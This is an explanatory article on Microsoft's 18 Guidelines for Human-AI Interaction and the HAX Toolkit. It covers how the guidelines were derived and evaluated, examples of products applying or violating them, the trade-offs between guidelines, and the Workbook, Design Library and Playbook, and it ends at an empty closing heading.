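# Microsoft's Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction and the HAX Toolkit

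## How the guidelines were made and tested, up to 2019

The Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction are 18 short rules for designing products in which people deal directly with artificial intelligence, such as search engines, voice assistants and mail programs that sort messages by importance. Saleema Amershi, a researcher at Microsoft, and twelve co-authors presented them in May 2019 at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction (HCI). Twelve of the thirteen worked for Microsoft, and the other, Dan Weld of the University of Washington, was a visiting researcher at the company. According to Microsoft's project page, *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (2019), the company's research arm collaborated with its Office product group and Aether, an internal advisory committee on responsible AI. In 2021 Microsoft built the HAX (Human-AI eXperience) Toolkit, a set of planning, design and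 testing aids, around the rules. The numbers G1 to G18 follow the order of the 2019 paper.

### Why the older usability rules were not enough

Interface designers had rules long before they designed for AI. Nielsen and Molich (1990), in *Heuristic Evaluation of User Interfaces*, offered nine, including "be consistent" and "prevent errors", at a time when the standard collections had about a thousand entries, which developers found intimidating. Jakob Nielsen revised the list to ten in 1994, keeping consistency and error prevention, and has not changed it since, as Nielsen (2023) notes in *The 10 Usability Heuristics Reimagined*.

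Short lists of this kind are used in heuristic evaluation, an inexpensive test in which a few people inspect an interface against the rules and write down the problems they see. Nielsen and Molich tried it in four experiments with evaluators who were not usability experts. A single evaluator found, on average, 51% of the known problems in the easiest case and 20% in the hardest. Three to five people found many more when their reports were pooled, because they overlooked different things. The two worst results came from audio-only telephone services, where each message was gone once it had played. Nielsen and Molich did not run user tests to check that the problems on their lists troubled real users, and neither did Amershi's team when it later adopted the method.

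AI makes both consistency and error prevention hard to achieve. *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "AI-infused systems" for products with AI features that users interact with directly. These features work from probabilities, so a barely noticeable change in lighting or background noise can alter their results. Results can also change as a system learns. An autocomplete feature, for example, may suggest different words for the same text after its language model is updated. Because many products personalise their results, two people who type the same query into a search engine can get different answers. Probabilistic systems will also sometimes make errors that interface design cannot prevent. An article for working designers, also titled *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Vorvoreanu, Amershi and Collisson, 2019), argues that the classic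 rules still apply but that AI needs additional ones.

Researchers had anticipated some of this. In *How Might People Interact with Agents*, an essay first published in 1994, Donald Norman (1997) argued that people must feel in control of software agents (programs that act on a user's behalf). He also called for safeguards and accurate expectations of what an agent can do. By 1999, the field was debating whether to build agents that automate work or better tools for "direct manipulation", in which users operate everything themselves. That year, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research proposed combining the two in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* and set out twelve principles for doing so. His example was LookOut, a program that scanned a user's mail and estimated whether the user wanted to schedule a meeting. Depending on that estimate, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened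 the calendar without asking.

Horvitz is also the last-named author of the 2019 paper, and he and his co-authors match 8 of the 18 guidelines to his principles. The wording is sometimes close to his. For example, his principle "maintaining working memory of recent interactions" is similar to G12, "Remember recent interactions", which the team first drafted as "Maintain working memory".

Advice on human-AI interaction was scattered across conferences on recommender systems, robotics, information retrieval and other fields, often as a remark near the end of a paper about something else.

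### From 168 recommendations to 18 rules

In the first phase, Amershi and colleagues gathered guidelines from inside Microsoft and from other companies, and compared them with a sample of AI products and with customers' reviews and bug reports. They also drew on public articles about AI design and the scholarly literature, which gave them 168 candidate rules in all. Three team members sorted these into 35 concepts by affinity diagramming, which means grouping similar notes into themes, and then cut the list to 20.

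The team rejected proposed guidelines for three reasons. "Build trust" was too vague to design for, "establish that the bot is not human" applied to only one kind of product, and "display output effectively" was good advice for any software. Dropping the rule about bots made sense because the guidelines had to cover step counters and route planners as well as chatbots, and Microsoft had already issued ten separate guidelines for conversational systems in November 2018. On trust, Mihaela Vorvoreanu, one of the authors, explained in Microsoft's announcement, *Guidelines for human-AI interaction design*, that the team wanted rules "specific and observable at the UI [user interface] level". The team still aimed to build trust and expected concrete, visible rules to help.

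In the second phase, eleven team members picked AI products they knew and spent an hour looking for cases where the products followed the 20 draft rules ("applications") or broke them ("violations"). They inspected 13 products or features, including mail filters, photo organisers, a navigation system and a social network's news feed. This was a modified heuristic evaluation, used to test the rules rather than the interfaces.

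Amershi and colleagues dropped rules that nobody could find applied in any product. One was to "explore vs. exploit in moderation", which concerns how often a learning system should try something new instead of repeating what has worked. Another was to "be especially conservative in the beginning". They thought both rules mattered to the people who build the model, but a designer cannot easily see or settle such matters in an interface. For the same reason they left out Horvitz's principle of inferring the best action from costs, benefits and uncertainties. This is a large omission, because the principle takes up much of his paper and governs whether a system should act at all.

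The team also merged rules. "Fallback to a human where appropriate" became a case of G10, "Scope services when in doubt", and "allow private mode" a case of G17, "Provide global controls". The 18 rules that came out of this had to fit a set form:

- a rule of action of about 3 to 10 words that starts with a verb;
- a one-sentence description to clear up ambiguities;
- no conjunctions.

The ban on conjunctions let evaluators give a single verdict on each guideline. They could not do this with the draft "allow efficient invocation, correction, and dismissal", because a product can be easy to call up but hard to correct. That draft became three guidelines: G7, "Support efficient invocation", G8, "Support efficient dismissal", and G9, "Support efficient correction". The limit on length was looser, and G2, "Make clear how well the system can do what it can do", has twelve words.

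### What 49 practitioners found in 20 products

For the third and largest phase, the team needed widely used products. They took 13 rankings of popular apps, software and websites in the United States, kept the top ten of each, and discarded games, offensive products and anything without AI in a main feature. They then chose two of the remaining products in each of ten categories: e-commerce, navigation, music recommenders, activity trackers, autocomplete, social networks, email, voice assistants, photo organisers and web search. Two of the 20 products were Microsoft's.

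Forty-nine people with at least a year's experience in HCI took part, usually two or three per product. Each received a document with examples of every guideline, then had a week to explore one AI feature and fill in a form. They decided whether each guideline applied to the feature. If it did, they described any applications and violations they had seen and rated each on a five-point scale from "clearly violated" to "clearly applied". They also rated how clear each guideline was.

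After cleaning, the study had 785 examples: 313 applications, 277 violations, 89 neutral ratings and 106 answers of "does not apply". The team had removed 55 duplicates and 14 responses on which two reviewers disagreed. They had also removed 73 "does not apply" answers from people who meant only that they could find no example, and reclassified another 20 as violations. Each correction looks reasonable, but together they cut the "does not apply" answers, the study's main evidence against a rule's relevance, from about 200 to 106.

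Amershi and colleagues count both applications and violations of a guideline as signs that it is relevant, and use the difference between the two to measure how widely products follow it. Products did well on G1 ("Make clear what the system can do"), G4 ("Show contextually relevant information") and G12. They often broke G2, G11 ("Make clear why the system did what it did") and G17. One navigation app called its suggested route the best without giving any criteria, and did not indicate how accurate its arrival times were. An email product gave users no control over its filter except turning it on or off. Amershi and colleagues point out that some products may withhold explanations deliberately, since a search engine that explained its rankings would help people who try to game them.

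Participants answered "does not apply" most often for three rules. G3, "Time services based on context", has little relevance to a product that never acts until the user asks. For G5, "Match relevant social norms", and G6, "Mitigate social biases", participants contradicted each other about the same kind of product. One saw no room for bias in a navigation app, "unless users are biased against fastest route". Another noticed that the app's design assumed healthy users, because it offered no way to set a walking speed. Participants also rated G5 and G6 the least clear of the 18, and several remarked on how hard it is to imagine social norms other than one's own. The authors concluded that applying these two rules well may take a diverse group of evaluators.

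Amershi and colleagues write that participants found at least one application or violation of every guideline in every product category, but they also report no instance of G10 in social networks or of G14, "Update and adapt cautiously", in activity trackers. Participants complained that a single session was too short to judge G10 or G14. They answered "does not apply" most often for voice assistants. Nielsen and Molich's telephone services had posed a similar difficulty.

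All these figures describe products from 2018, and the team consulted its rankings in July of that year. The figures don't show which guidelines products follow or break today.

### Rewording the rules

In the third phase, participants also mistook one guideline for another 56 times, and the team rewrote nine guidelines in response. G1 and G2 had begun as a single rule, "Set appropriate expectations", which the team came to regard as too general to observe in an interface. For the study with practitioners, they split it into "Make capabilities clear" and "Set expectations of quality". Participants confused these two five times, and confused the first with the draft of G11 eight times. The team then gave all three parallel wording, so that G1 covers what the system can do, G2 how well it does it, and G11 why it did something. They also changed the description of G2 from the "level of performance"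 a system can deliver to how often it may make mistakes.

In the fourth phase, 11 experts in user experience compared the old and new versions of the nine revised guidelines. They preferred the new version of every guideline except G15, "Encourage granular feedback". The team kept that revision anyway because nine of the 11 could now easily tell G15 from G17. Ten experts agreed that G1 and G2 differ in meaning, but five still found them hard to tell apart. Vorvoreanu and colleagues told designers that experts had confirmed the guidelines to be "clear and specific", which slightly overstates the result for G1 and G2.

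### How far the evidence reaches

Microsoft's process was unusually open for the industry. *A Comparative Analysis of Industry Human-AI Interaction Guidelines* (Wright, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compared Microsoft's 18 guidelines with the 113 that Google published in May 2019 and the 59 that Apple published a month later. Of the three companies, only Microsoft had explained how it developed and evaluated its guidelines.

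The team recruited the 49 participants through mailing lists inside one large software company, and the 11 experts in the fourth phase came from the same company. The company's values may therefore have influenced the results. Amershi and colleagues reply that 11 of the participants were external, that questions about whether a sentence is clear or an example fits leave little room for company values, and that few people can have received all their training and experience at one firm. The 11 external participants appear to be the 11 interns, who were outsiders only in a limited sense. The reply is fair for questions of wording but weaker for G5 and G6, where judgments depended on who made them.

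The payment scheme may have mattered as much. Participants earned between $50 and $70, depending on how many applications and violations they illustrated with screenshots. They earned nothing extra for answering "does not apply". People tend to find examples when their instructions and pay both encourage it, which is some reason to discount the evidence that the guidelines are relevant, though not to dismiss it.

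The authors doubted that general guidelines would suffice for voice products, or for high-risk uses such as surgical robots and semi-autonomous cars. They warned that a system could satisfy G5 ("Match relevant social norms") and G6 ("Mitigate social biases") and still damage people's livelihoods. They also expected some guidelines to conflict. For example, if a complex model keeps learning from its users (G13, "Learn from user behavior"), the system may be unable to show them what their actions will change (G16, "Convey the consequences of user actions"). Microsoft therefore advised against using the guidelines as a simple checklist.

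The four phases showed that practitioners could understand most of the rules and find examples of them in a wide range of products. *Assessing Human-AI Interaction Early through Factorial Surveys* (Li, Vorvoreanu and colleagues, 2023) describes the validation in much the same terms and notes two common ways to test new design rules. Researchers can count the usability problems that evaluators find with the new rules, often comparing the results with those from Nielsen's ten heuristics, or they can redesign a product to follow the rules and let users try both versions. The 2019 study resembled the first method but lacked the comparison, and it did not attempt the second. The violations it counted were therefore practitioners' judgements, not records of users having difficulty. Vorvoreanu and Amershi did not examine whether people are better off with products that follow the rules until later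 experiments.

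## What the 18 guidelines ask of designers

Amershi and colleagues sort the guidelines into four stages by when a user is likely to need them, though they call the sorting rough. The table gives each guideline's original wording and a paraphrase of its one-sentence description.

| Stage | Guideline | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Initially | G1. Make clear what the system can do | Show users which tasks the AI can handle |
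| | G2. Make clear how well the system can do what it can do | Show how often it may be wrong |
| During interaction | G3. Time services based on context | Act or interrupt when it suits the user's task and surroundings |
| | G4. Show contextually relevant information | Display what bears on the task at hand |
| | G5. Match relevant social norms | Behave as users expect in their social and cultural setting |
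| | G6. Mitigate social biases | Avoid reinforcing unfair stereotypes |
| When wrong | G7. Support efficient invocation | Make the AI easy to call up |
| | G8. Support efficient dismissal | Make it easy to ignore or get rid of |
| | G9. Support efficient correction | Make its mistakes easy to repair |
| | G10. Scope services when in doubt | Ask, or do less, when the user's goal is unclear |
| | G11. Make clear why the system did what it did | Give users access to an explanation |
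| Over time | G12. Remember recent interactions | Keep a short-term memory that users can refer to |
| | G13. Learn from user behavior | Personalise by learning from what users do |
| | G14. Update and adapt cautiously | Limit disruptive changes |
| | G15. Encourage granular feedback | Let users state preferences as they go |
| | G16. Convey the consequences of user actions | Show how an action will affect the AI's later behaviour |
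| | G17. Provide global controls | Offer settings for what the AI monitors and how it behaves everywhere |
| | G18. Notify users about changes | Announce new or altered capabilities |

The paper's appendix gives three examples of products following each guideline and three of products breaking it. Practitioners in the study supplied the examples, and the authors removed the product names.

### Setting expectations

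Four guidelines cover telling users what a system can do (G1), how often it makes mistakes (G2), why it did something (G11) and what has changed (G18). The navigation app with the unexplained "best" route shows how G1, G2 and G11 differ. Its search bar listed example searches, so new users could see what the app could do (G1). It did not show how accurate its arrival times were, even by comparing predicted and actual times after a trip (G2), and it did not explain its choice of route (G11). A note that arrival times are usually right to within five minutes would have satisfied G2, but users would still not have known why the app chose that route.

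G1 and G2 are the hardest pair to separate. Microsoft's *Make clear what the system can do*, a page of the HAX Toolkit, gives the example of a fitness tracker that counts steps but may not be able to track cycling or sleep. G1 applies when users expect it to track those activities, because they have misjudged what it can do. Microsoft's *Make clear how well the system can do what it can do* says the same tracker may miss steps on stairs or mistake sitting in a swing for walking. These errors fall under G2 because they occur in counting steps, which the tracker is meant to do.

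Practitioners needed little evidence to conclude that a product followed G2. One rated the phrase "we think you'll like" in a music service as a clear application. Another gave an email product credit for calling its filter "magic", partly because the word suggested that the makers could not explain the filter and that it might go wrong. The description of G2 requires a product to convey how often the AI is wrong, and neither phrase does. Such vagueness could do real damage in some products. Microsoft mentions judges who use AI in sentencing and may trust a recommendation that is wrong or biased. People can also trust a system too little and reject correct advice.

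An explanation under G11 can be local, covering one result, or global, covering the whole system. One online shop offered a local explanation through a "Why recommended" link. An email product listed the factors that affected its filter, but the participant who tested it could not tell whether they all counted equally. Microsoft's *Make clear why the system did what it did* advises designers to apply the rule judiciously, because the mere presence of an explanation can increase trust in a system, even when the system is wrong. A designer who adds explanations for G11 may therefore undo work done for G2.

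Users' expectations also go out of date, which is why G18 exists. Another navigation app introduced important new features with small on-screen callouts, and used pop-ups for new features that needed the user's explicit attention. A participant testing a music service noticed that its recommendations felt slightly different every week and found no explanation. Another objected that a search engine did not announce changes to its algorithm, even one that would make its pictures of chief executives more diverse.

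### Missed, unwanted and wrong actions

An AI feature that guesses what people want may do nothing when they need it, act when they don't, or act at the right moment and get the result wrong. In their article for designers, Amershi and colleagues match these failures to the guidelines on invocation (G7), dismissal (G8) and correction (G9).

The navigation app again illustrates all three guidelines. It remembered where users had parked and offered them a route back to the car. If it failed to record the spot, or if they wanted to save where they had chained up a bicycle, they could not find a way to start the feature themselves, which broke G7. If it recorded the wrong spot, they could drag the location to the right one on the map, as G9 recommends. The app also suggested destinations from users' calendars, but users could not remove them, which broke G8.

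Dismissal can take very little effort. One voice assistant stopped listening if the user said "nevermind" or stayed silent. But one autocomplete feature had no dismiss button, so users had to close the whole keyboard to get rid of the suggestions. The rule also applies to software that writes at length. Microsoft's *Copilot in Word* describes an icon that closes the drafting window in the company's AI writing assistant and a button that stops the assistant while it is still producing text.

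Correction matters most when the output is partly right. Microsoft's *Support efficient correction* (2021) gives the example of a driver who accepts a suggested route but wants to avoid roadworks on one stretch. The driver should be able to change that stretch and keep the rest. An activity tracker in the study fell short because users could delete a step count but not edit it. One search engine did better: it showed users that it had corrected a misspelt query and let them return to their own version with one click.

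The stage name "when wrong" fits G7 poorly. One of the study's clear applications was a voice assistant's wake command, which people say every time they use the product, whether or not anything has gone wrong.

### When to act, ask or wait

Under G10, a system that is unsure what its user wants can either ask or do less. In Microsoft's *Scope services when in doubt* (2021), an assistant that is unsure whom to call asks whether the user means Bill G. or Bill C., because answering can be less trouble than calling the wrong person. An autocomplete feature in the study usually did less, offering three or four words instead of inserting one. LookOut, the scheduling program that Horvitz described in 1999, opened the calendar at the relevant week if it could not work out the day and time. The navigation app violated G10 by not suggesting nearby restaurants when it could not find a particular one.

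G10 leaves open how much doubt is too much. Horvitz had already given a way to calculate it. Let p be the probability that the user wants a service, given the evidence, which for LookOut was the text of an email. Each possible outcome has a utility u, a measure of its value to the user on a scale from 0 to 1. The expected utility (EU) of a choice is the average of its two possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

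EU(act) = p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

EU(wait) = p × u(wait, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(wait, unwanted)

The system should act if EU(act) is the larger of the two. Setting them equal and solving for p gives the threshold p*, above which acting beats waiting:

p* = C / (B + C)

B is the benefit of wanted help, u(act, wanted) − u(wait, wanted), and C is the loss from unwanted help, u(wait, unwanted) − u(act, unwanted). The following example uses invented figures.

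| The program's choice | User wants the calendar | User does not want it |
|---|---|---|
| Open the calendar | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Wait | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Ask first | 0.9 | 0.7 |

With these figures B is 0.4 and C is 0.8, so p* is 0.8 / 1.2, or about 0.67. If the program can only act or wait, it should open the calendar when the probability that the user wants it is above 67%.

Horvitz then adds the option of asking. A needless question usually bothers people less than a needless action, but a question before a wanted action delays them briefly. In the example, the expected utility is 1 − 0.4p for waiting, 0.7 + 0.2p for asking and 0.2 + 0.8p for acting. The program should therefore wait when p is below 0.5, ask when it is between 0.5 and about 0.83, and act when it is higher. The middle range gives a numerical meaning to "in doubt" in G10.

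The threshold is higher when the user is absorbed in another task, because an interruption does more harm, and lower when the user is in a hurry, because waiting does more harm. Interface design also shifts it. Suppose again that the program can only act or wait. If easier dismissal (G8) raised the value of an unwanted calendar from 0.2 to 0.6, p* would fall from 0.67 to 0.5. If instead a handy button (G7) raised the value of waiting from 0.6 to 0.8 for someone who wants the calendar, p* would rise from 0.67 to 0.8, because there is less reason to act unasked when people can easily call up the product.

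Amershi and colleagues left this rule out of the 18 because it belongs in the model, but they hoped that designers and model developers would work on it together, for instance by showing users several options until the model is accurate enough to act by itself. The interface and the model are less separate than this suggests. Microsoft tells developers to follow G10 by building AI that can compute its own uncertainty, which is also work on the model. A participant who examined an email filter could not tell whether it was ever unsure. Horvitz had put some of the calculation in the interface by letting LookOut's users set the thresholds for asking and acting.

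### Feedback, settings and learning

Users can influence an AI system's behavior one result at a time (G15, *Encourage granular feedback*) or as a whole (G17, *Provide global controls*). Microsoft's example for G15 is an entertainment service that encourages people to rate each recommendation. Its examples for G17 are parental controls in a search engine and a setting that denies a phone app access to the user's location. G17 originally referred to "coarse controls", and several evaluators mistook changes in settings for corrections under G9. The team then added the word "global" to the guideline.

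In an email program, a user who moves a wrongly filtered message back to the inbox corrects one mistake (G9). A user who marks a message as important expresses a preference that the filter can learn from (G15), and one email product in the study allowed this. A setting to never filter mail from the user's manager would be a global control (G17). A single click may fall under both G9 and G15 if it corrects a mistake and also gives feedback.

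Under G17, global controls should cover both what a system monitors and how it behaves. Microsoft's *Windows Copilot* gives two examples from the AI assistant built into Windows, both of which are settings that affect its answers. Users could choose between results from their work files or the web, and between more creative, balanced or precise styles of conversation. A participant who tested a music service wanted control over monitoring, but found no way to stop the service from tracking what people listened to.

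G16 exists because feedback is of limited use to people who cannot tell what it does. When users of one music service tapped like or dislike, a pop-up told them they would get more or fewer similar recommendations. On a social network, a participant could follow, like and unfollow but could not see the effect: "It just sorta happens." Microsoft's *Convey the consequences of user actions* recommends showing the effect before or after the action. For example, when someone tags a friend in one picture, a photo app could show which other pictures will change.

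Systems also learn from behaviour that users did not intend as feedback (G13). The example in Microsoft's *Learn from user behavior* is a writing assistant that picks up its user's style and stops recommending what the user has dismissed. Practitioners found such learning hard to confirm, and all three applications of G13 in the appendix are hedged with phrases such as "My guess is" or "I think". They were more confident when they reported that a system had not learned. One participant clicked only on recipes from the same four websites, yet the search engine rarely showed them. Another complained that the navigation app never learned from drivers who kept refusing a highway with stop-and-go traffic.

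A system that learns will also change, and G14 is meant to keep those changes from disrupting people's work. One music service updated the songs listed below a user's selection but not those above it. A social network sometimes scrolled people back to the first post while they were watching a video further down. Microsoft's *Update and adapt cautiously* tells developers to consider the scale and rate of changes, and to check that an updated model does not make new errors on tasks the old one did well, where users may have stopped checking the results.

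### Context, norms and memory

G3 covers when a system acts, and G4 covers what it displays. One email product violated G3 by sending notifications about messages it had classed as unimportant. Horvitz had earlier measured how long people read a message before they called up LookOut, and found that they waited longer with longer messages, though not in direct proportion. LookOut used this result to delay its offers of help.

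G12 covers short-term memory, and G13 covers user habits that a system learns over time. A search engine followed G12 when a participant looked up the actor Benjamin Bratt and then asked "who is he married to". A voice assistant violated G12 by accepting the same reminder twice without detecting the duplicate.

Social norms (G5) range from tone of voice to office hierarchy. An activity tracker told its user to stand up regardless of whether the user was in a meeting or at lunch with a friend. An email filter had access to the company hierarchy but gave no sign that it would put messages from a person's direct manager in the right tab. On bias (G6), one participant found that an autocomplete feature offered both "him" and "her", while another found that the same product handled Western-sounding names correctly but did worse with others. A voice assistant had a female voice by default, which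 one participant thought reinforced the stereotype of the female secretary, although users could switch to a male voice. Amershi and colleagues suggest that designers may need training or special tools to notice such problems, and name GenderMag, a method for finding gender bias in software.

### Where the guidelines conflict

Participants made two complaints about the same online shop that are hard to fix together. Someone who was looking at paper towels still got recommendations related to tennis balls, a violation of G4 ("Show contextually relevant information"). Someone who had been looking at tennis balls clicked on one camera, and all the recommendations switched to electronics, a violation of G14 ("Update and adapt cautiously"). If the shop reacts faster, it will do better on G4 but worse on G14. One search engine avoided this problem by keeping the results in the same order when a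 user returned from one of them and showing new suggestions in a separate box.

The conflict that Amershi and colleagues discuss, between G13 ("Learn from user behavior") and G16 ("Convey the consequences of user actions"), is harder to resolve. If an email filter runs on fixed rules, its designer can promise that mail from a certain sender will reach the inbox from now on. With a complex model that is still learning, even the developers may be unable to predict the effect of one click. A simpler model would make the promise possible but would probably be less accurate. The music service's pop-up avoided the problem by saying only that users would get more or fewer recommendations of the same sort, which is true but tells them little.

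Other combinations of guidelines need similar compromises. A question asked under G10 ("Scope services when in doubt") and a pop-up shown under G18 ("Notify users about changes") both interrupt the user, and G3 ("Time services based on context") is meant to limit interruptions. The 2019 paper does not rank the guidelines, and it leaves the question of how designers handle these trade-offs in practice to later research, so a team that has to choose between two guidelines will need to study its own users.

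G5 ("Match relevant social norms") and G6 ("Mitigate social biases") barely begin to deal with ethics, as the authors concede. Software that advises judges could follow both by being courteous and treating every group alike, yet still make a mistaken recommendation that lengthens someone's prison term. Better explanations and easier correction might help a judge catch the mistake, but none of the 18 guidelines covers whether to use AI for sentencing in the first place.

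## The HAX Toolkit and its use in industry, from 2021

Product teams had trouble applying the guidelines after 2019, and Microsoft designed the parts of the HAX Toolkit around these difficulties. Microsoft's *The HAX Toolkit story* describes three of them. Teams came to the guidelines late, although some guidelines affect what data to collect and how to train the model. They struggled to choose among the many ways to implement a guideline. They also found many interaction problems near the end of development, when fixes usually cost more.

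Microsoft made the HAX Workbook, a spreadsheet that a whole team fills in together, to address late planning. To help teams choose among solutions, it made a set of design patterns and a Design Library to hold them. It also made the HAX Playbook, which generates likely failures, to address their late discovery. Microsoft released all of these with the guidelines in July 2021.

### Planning with the Workbook

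Microsoft developed the Workbook with more than 40 AI practitioners in various roles and tested it with product teams. In Microsoft's launch announcement, *New toolkit aims to help teams create responsible human-AI experiences*, Mihaela Vorvoreanu explained that the Workbook is meant for teams that know roughly what they want to build but have not settled the details. Designers, AI specialists, project managers and engineers should all take part. Teams had told Microsoft that many of the guidelines were "based upon the engineering more than the design", and that a product would be too rigid if its specification left them out.

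Microsoft's *HAX Workbook* (2021) sets out five steps:

1. Select the guidelines that are relevant to the planned product.
2. Estimate what the high-impact guidelines will require of the interface, the AI, the data and the engineering.
3. Outline these requirements for each guideline, beginning with those of high impact, and give the work a "T-shirt size" (small, medium, large and so on).
4. Decide which guidelines to implement, weighing their impact on users against their cost.
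5. Track progress.

Steps 2 and 3 overlap, and no step covers how to identify which guidelines have a high impact, so the team has to judge that for itself.

Suppose a team adding spoken search to a recipe website selects G2 ("Make clear how well the system can do what it can do"), G9 ("Support efficient correction") and G10 ("Scope services when in doubt"). G9 could be a small job, because an editable text box showing the transcript may be enough. G10 is a medium one, because the program can only ask about a doubtful word if the speech recogniser returns confidence scores and alternative transcripts. G2 could be a large one, because the team would need recordings from real kitchens to learn how often the recogniser fails near a running tap. G10 would be expensive to follow if the designers raised it only after the engineers had bought a recogniser that returns a single transcript.

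### Patterns and examples in the Design Library

Teams that had chosen a guideline wanted advice that was, in the words of one, "trusted and credible" and not biased towards one point of view. In response, Microsoft researchers analysed hundreds of examples from everyday AI products, along with research on human-AI interaction, and turned the common solutions into patterns (*Design patterns*, 2021). Each pattern gives the problem, the solution, when and how to use it, its benefits for users, and common pitfalls. The patterns do not depend on a particular kind of interface. Designers who work with AI checked them for usability and usefulness.

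The Design Library is a database of the patterns and of real products that use them. People can filter it by guideline, product category and type of application. At launch it had 33 patterns for 8 of the 18 guidelines. In May 2026 Microsoft's *HAX Design Library* had 34, still for 8 guidelines.

| Guideline | Patterns | Example of a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| G1. Make clear what the system can do | 5 | Demonstrate possible system inputs |
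| G2. Make clear how well the system can do what it can do | 4 | Provide low performance alerts |
| G9. Support efficient correction | 5 | Undo automated actions |
| G10. Scope services when in doubt | 3 | Disambiguate before acting |
| G11. Make clear why the system did what it did | 7 | Example-based explanations |
| G14. Update and adapt cautiously | 2 | Immediate, partial, non-disruptive updates |
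| G15. Encourage granular feedback | 4 | Reporting inappropriate content |
| G16. Convey the consequences of user actions | 4 | Remind users of a past action's consequences |

The total slightly overstates the number of separate solutions, because one pattern for G1 is to use the explanation patterns of G11, and one for G9 is to carry out G9 through G15. G11 has the most patterns, although Microsoft's *Guideline 11* warns that explanations can cause overreliance.

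Ten of the guidelines have no patterns, including some that badly need them, such as G5 ("Match relevant social norms") and G6 ("Mitigate social biases"), which are unclear, and G17 ("Provide global controls"), which is often violated. For these guidelines, teams have examples but no detailed advice on when a solution fits or how it can fail.

The recipe team has more patterns to choose from, with 12 across its three guidelines. It could warn users when the kitchen is too noisy (a low performance alert), ask whether someone wants dinner in fifteen minutes or fifty (disambiguation), and offer the keyboard if speech recognition fails twice (falling back to another strategy).

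### Looking for failures with the Playbook

Before building the AI Playbook, Hong, Fourney and colleagues interviewed 12 practitioners at a large technology company who worked on products that process natural language (*Planning for Natural Language Failures with the AI Playbook*, 2021). Many teams made no prototypes or tried out only idealised scenarios in which the AI worked. The practitioners lacked suitable tools and had tight deadlines.

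The Playbook helps teams plan for more than the ideal case with little effort. Someone on the team answers a few questions about the planned system, and the tool generates likely scenarios of success and failure. Microsoft's *HAX Playbook* (2021) explains that this is possible before there is anything to test because AI models simplify the world, which makes some types of failure foreseeable. The team can export the scenarios to its project-tracking software, so that somebody has to deal with each one before release. The tool also provides advice on simulating the AI's behaviour for early tests with users.

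The most common errors in a speech search feature include faulty transcription and background noise. The recipe team could test how people respond to faulty transcription without using any AI. A participant asks for a meal in fifteen minutes, a colleague behind the scenes puts up results for fifty, and the team watches whether the participant notices and finds the text box. If most people don't notice, the text box needs more work than it appeared to in the Workbook. A list of common failures will not cover everything, so the team would still have to realise by itself that a cook with dough on both hands cannot use the planned keyboard fallback.

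Hong and colleagues evaluated the tool and reported that it had the potential to encourage teams to give failures priority alongside ideal scenarios, and to standardise how they describe failures from the user's point of view. It could also act as a "boundary object", a shared reference that designers, data scientists and engineers each use in their own way. These benefits concern planning, and the evaluation did not settle whether the finished products fail less often or let people recover more easily.

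### Who uses the toolkit

Most of the public evidence of the toolkit's use comes from Microsoft itself. In the launch announcement, Justin Wagle, a data science manager at the company, said his team had piloted the Workbook on Flagged Search, a feature of Microsoft's Family Safety app. He said it helped the team explain the system to consumers and find out where it could go wrong, and that they had since made it part of every project. Priscila Angulo Lopez, a data scientist on a Microsoft security data team, said the Workbook session was the only one in which all the disciplines discussed the machine-learning model together. Her team learned in the session that a solution already in place would not solve the user's problem.

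Angulo Lopez's account is stronger evidence than general praise because it names a mistake that the team caught. But both people quoted work for Microsoft, which selected their stories, and neither gave figures for the time saved or the quality of the product. Both praised only the Workbook, and the announcement quotes nobody who had used the Playbook or the patterns on a product.

Microsoft's account includes one user from outside the company, Julie Stanford, who lectures at Stanford University and runs a design firm. After hearing Amershi speak at the university, she made the guidelines central to the interface part of her course on design for AI. Her students evaluate existing AI products against the guidelines, then choose the most relevant ones for an AI feature of their own, and she uses the guidelines to grade the results. At her firm, she used G1 and G2 to explain a problem to a client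 whose customers expected a product to learn from its mistakes, which it could not do. This is good evidence that the guidelines can be taught and help people talk about a product, although it is a single teacher's account, published by Microsoft.

The number of Microsoft teams that use the toolkit is not public. On the toolkit's home page, *Hands-on tools for building effective human-AI experiences*, Microsoft invites teams to mix and match the tools according to their needs. It mentions no rule requiring its own teams to use them, either there or in the launch announcement. Wagle's account seems to describe one team's decision.

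Independent evidence is thinner and less direct. Yildirim, Pushkarna and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating How Practitioners Use Human-AI Guidelines*, interviewed people who used Google's guidance and found that 11 of the interviewees' 23 teams had written their own AI design resources. Some interviewees had compared several published sources while doing so, and the researchers list Microsoft's guidelines among the examples. The guidelines may therefore reach products through internal documents that no longer carry Microsoft's name, which would make their influence hard to measure. Researchers who compare or test sets of guidelines regularly cite the 2019 paper, but these citations are little evidence that designers use the guidelines.

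### How Google's and Apple's guidance differs

In 2019, a team could already choose among advice from Microsoft, Google and Apple. Microsoft had arranged its rules by when a user needs them. Google arranged its *People + AI Guidebook* by subjects that a developer has to keep in mind, such as data collection and explainability, and Apple divided its guidance into the inputs and outputs of a system.

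Wright and colleagues sorted 194 statements from Microsoft's, Google's and Apple's guidelines into common categories and compared the proportions. Nearly 40% of Microsoft's guidelines concerned users' expectations and mental models, meaning their ideas of how a system works. Google had much more on training data and the training process than the other two, which had little or nothing. Only Apple covered calibration, the initial adjustment of a model to one person, with advice such as letting people cancel it at any time. All three covered fairness thinly and often vaguely.

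These percentages count statements, and Microsoft has only 18 rules, so its 40% is about seven rules. They also classify rules by subject, which doesn't show what work a rule requires. By this count, very few of Microsoft's rules are about the model, yet the teams that tried to apply them complained that they required so much engineering.

The companies' material has since become more alike in form. By 2023 the guidebook from Google's People + AI Research (PAIR) team had case studies, a glossary and a workshop kit with instructions for the facilitator, which serves some of the same purposes as the Workbook. It also had design patterns, each with an "anti-pattern" that shows what to avoid. The guidebook's chapter *Errors + Graceful Failure* comes with a worksheet and begins with questions for the product team, such as when users will regard a low-confidence prediction as an error and whether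 they can move forward after the AI has failed. Microsoft's G9 and G10 address similar problems in eight words altogether, plus a line of description each, so they teach less than Google's chapter but are quicker to check a product against.

### What practitioners found missing in Google's guidebook

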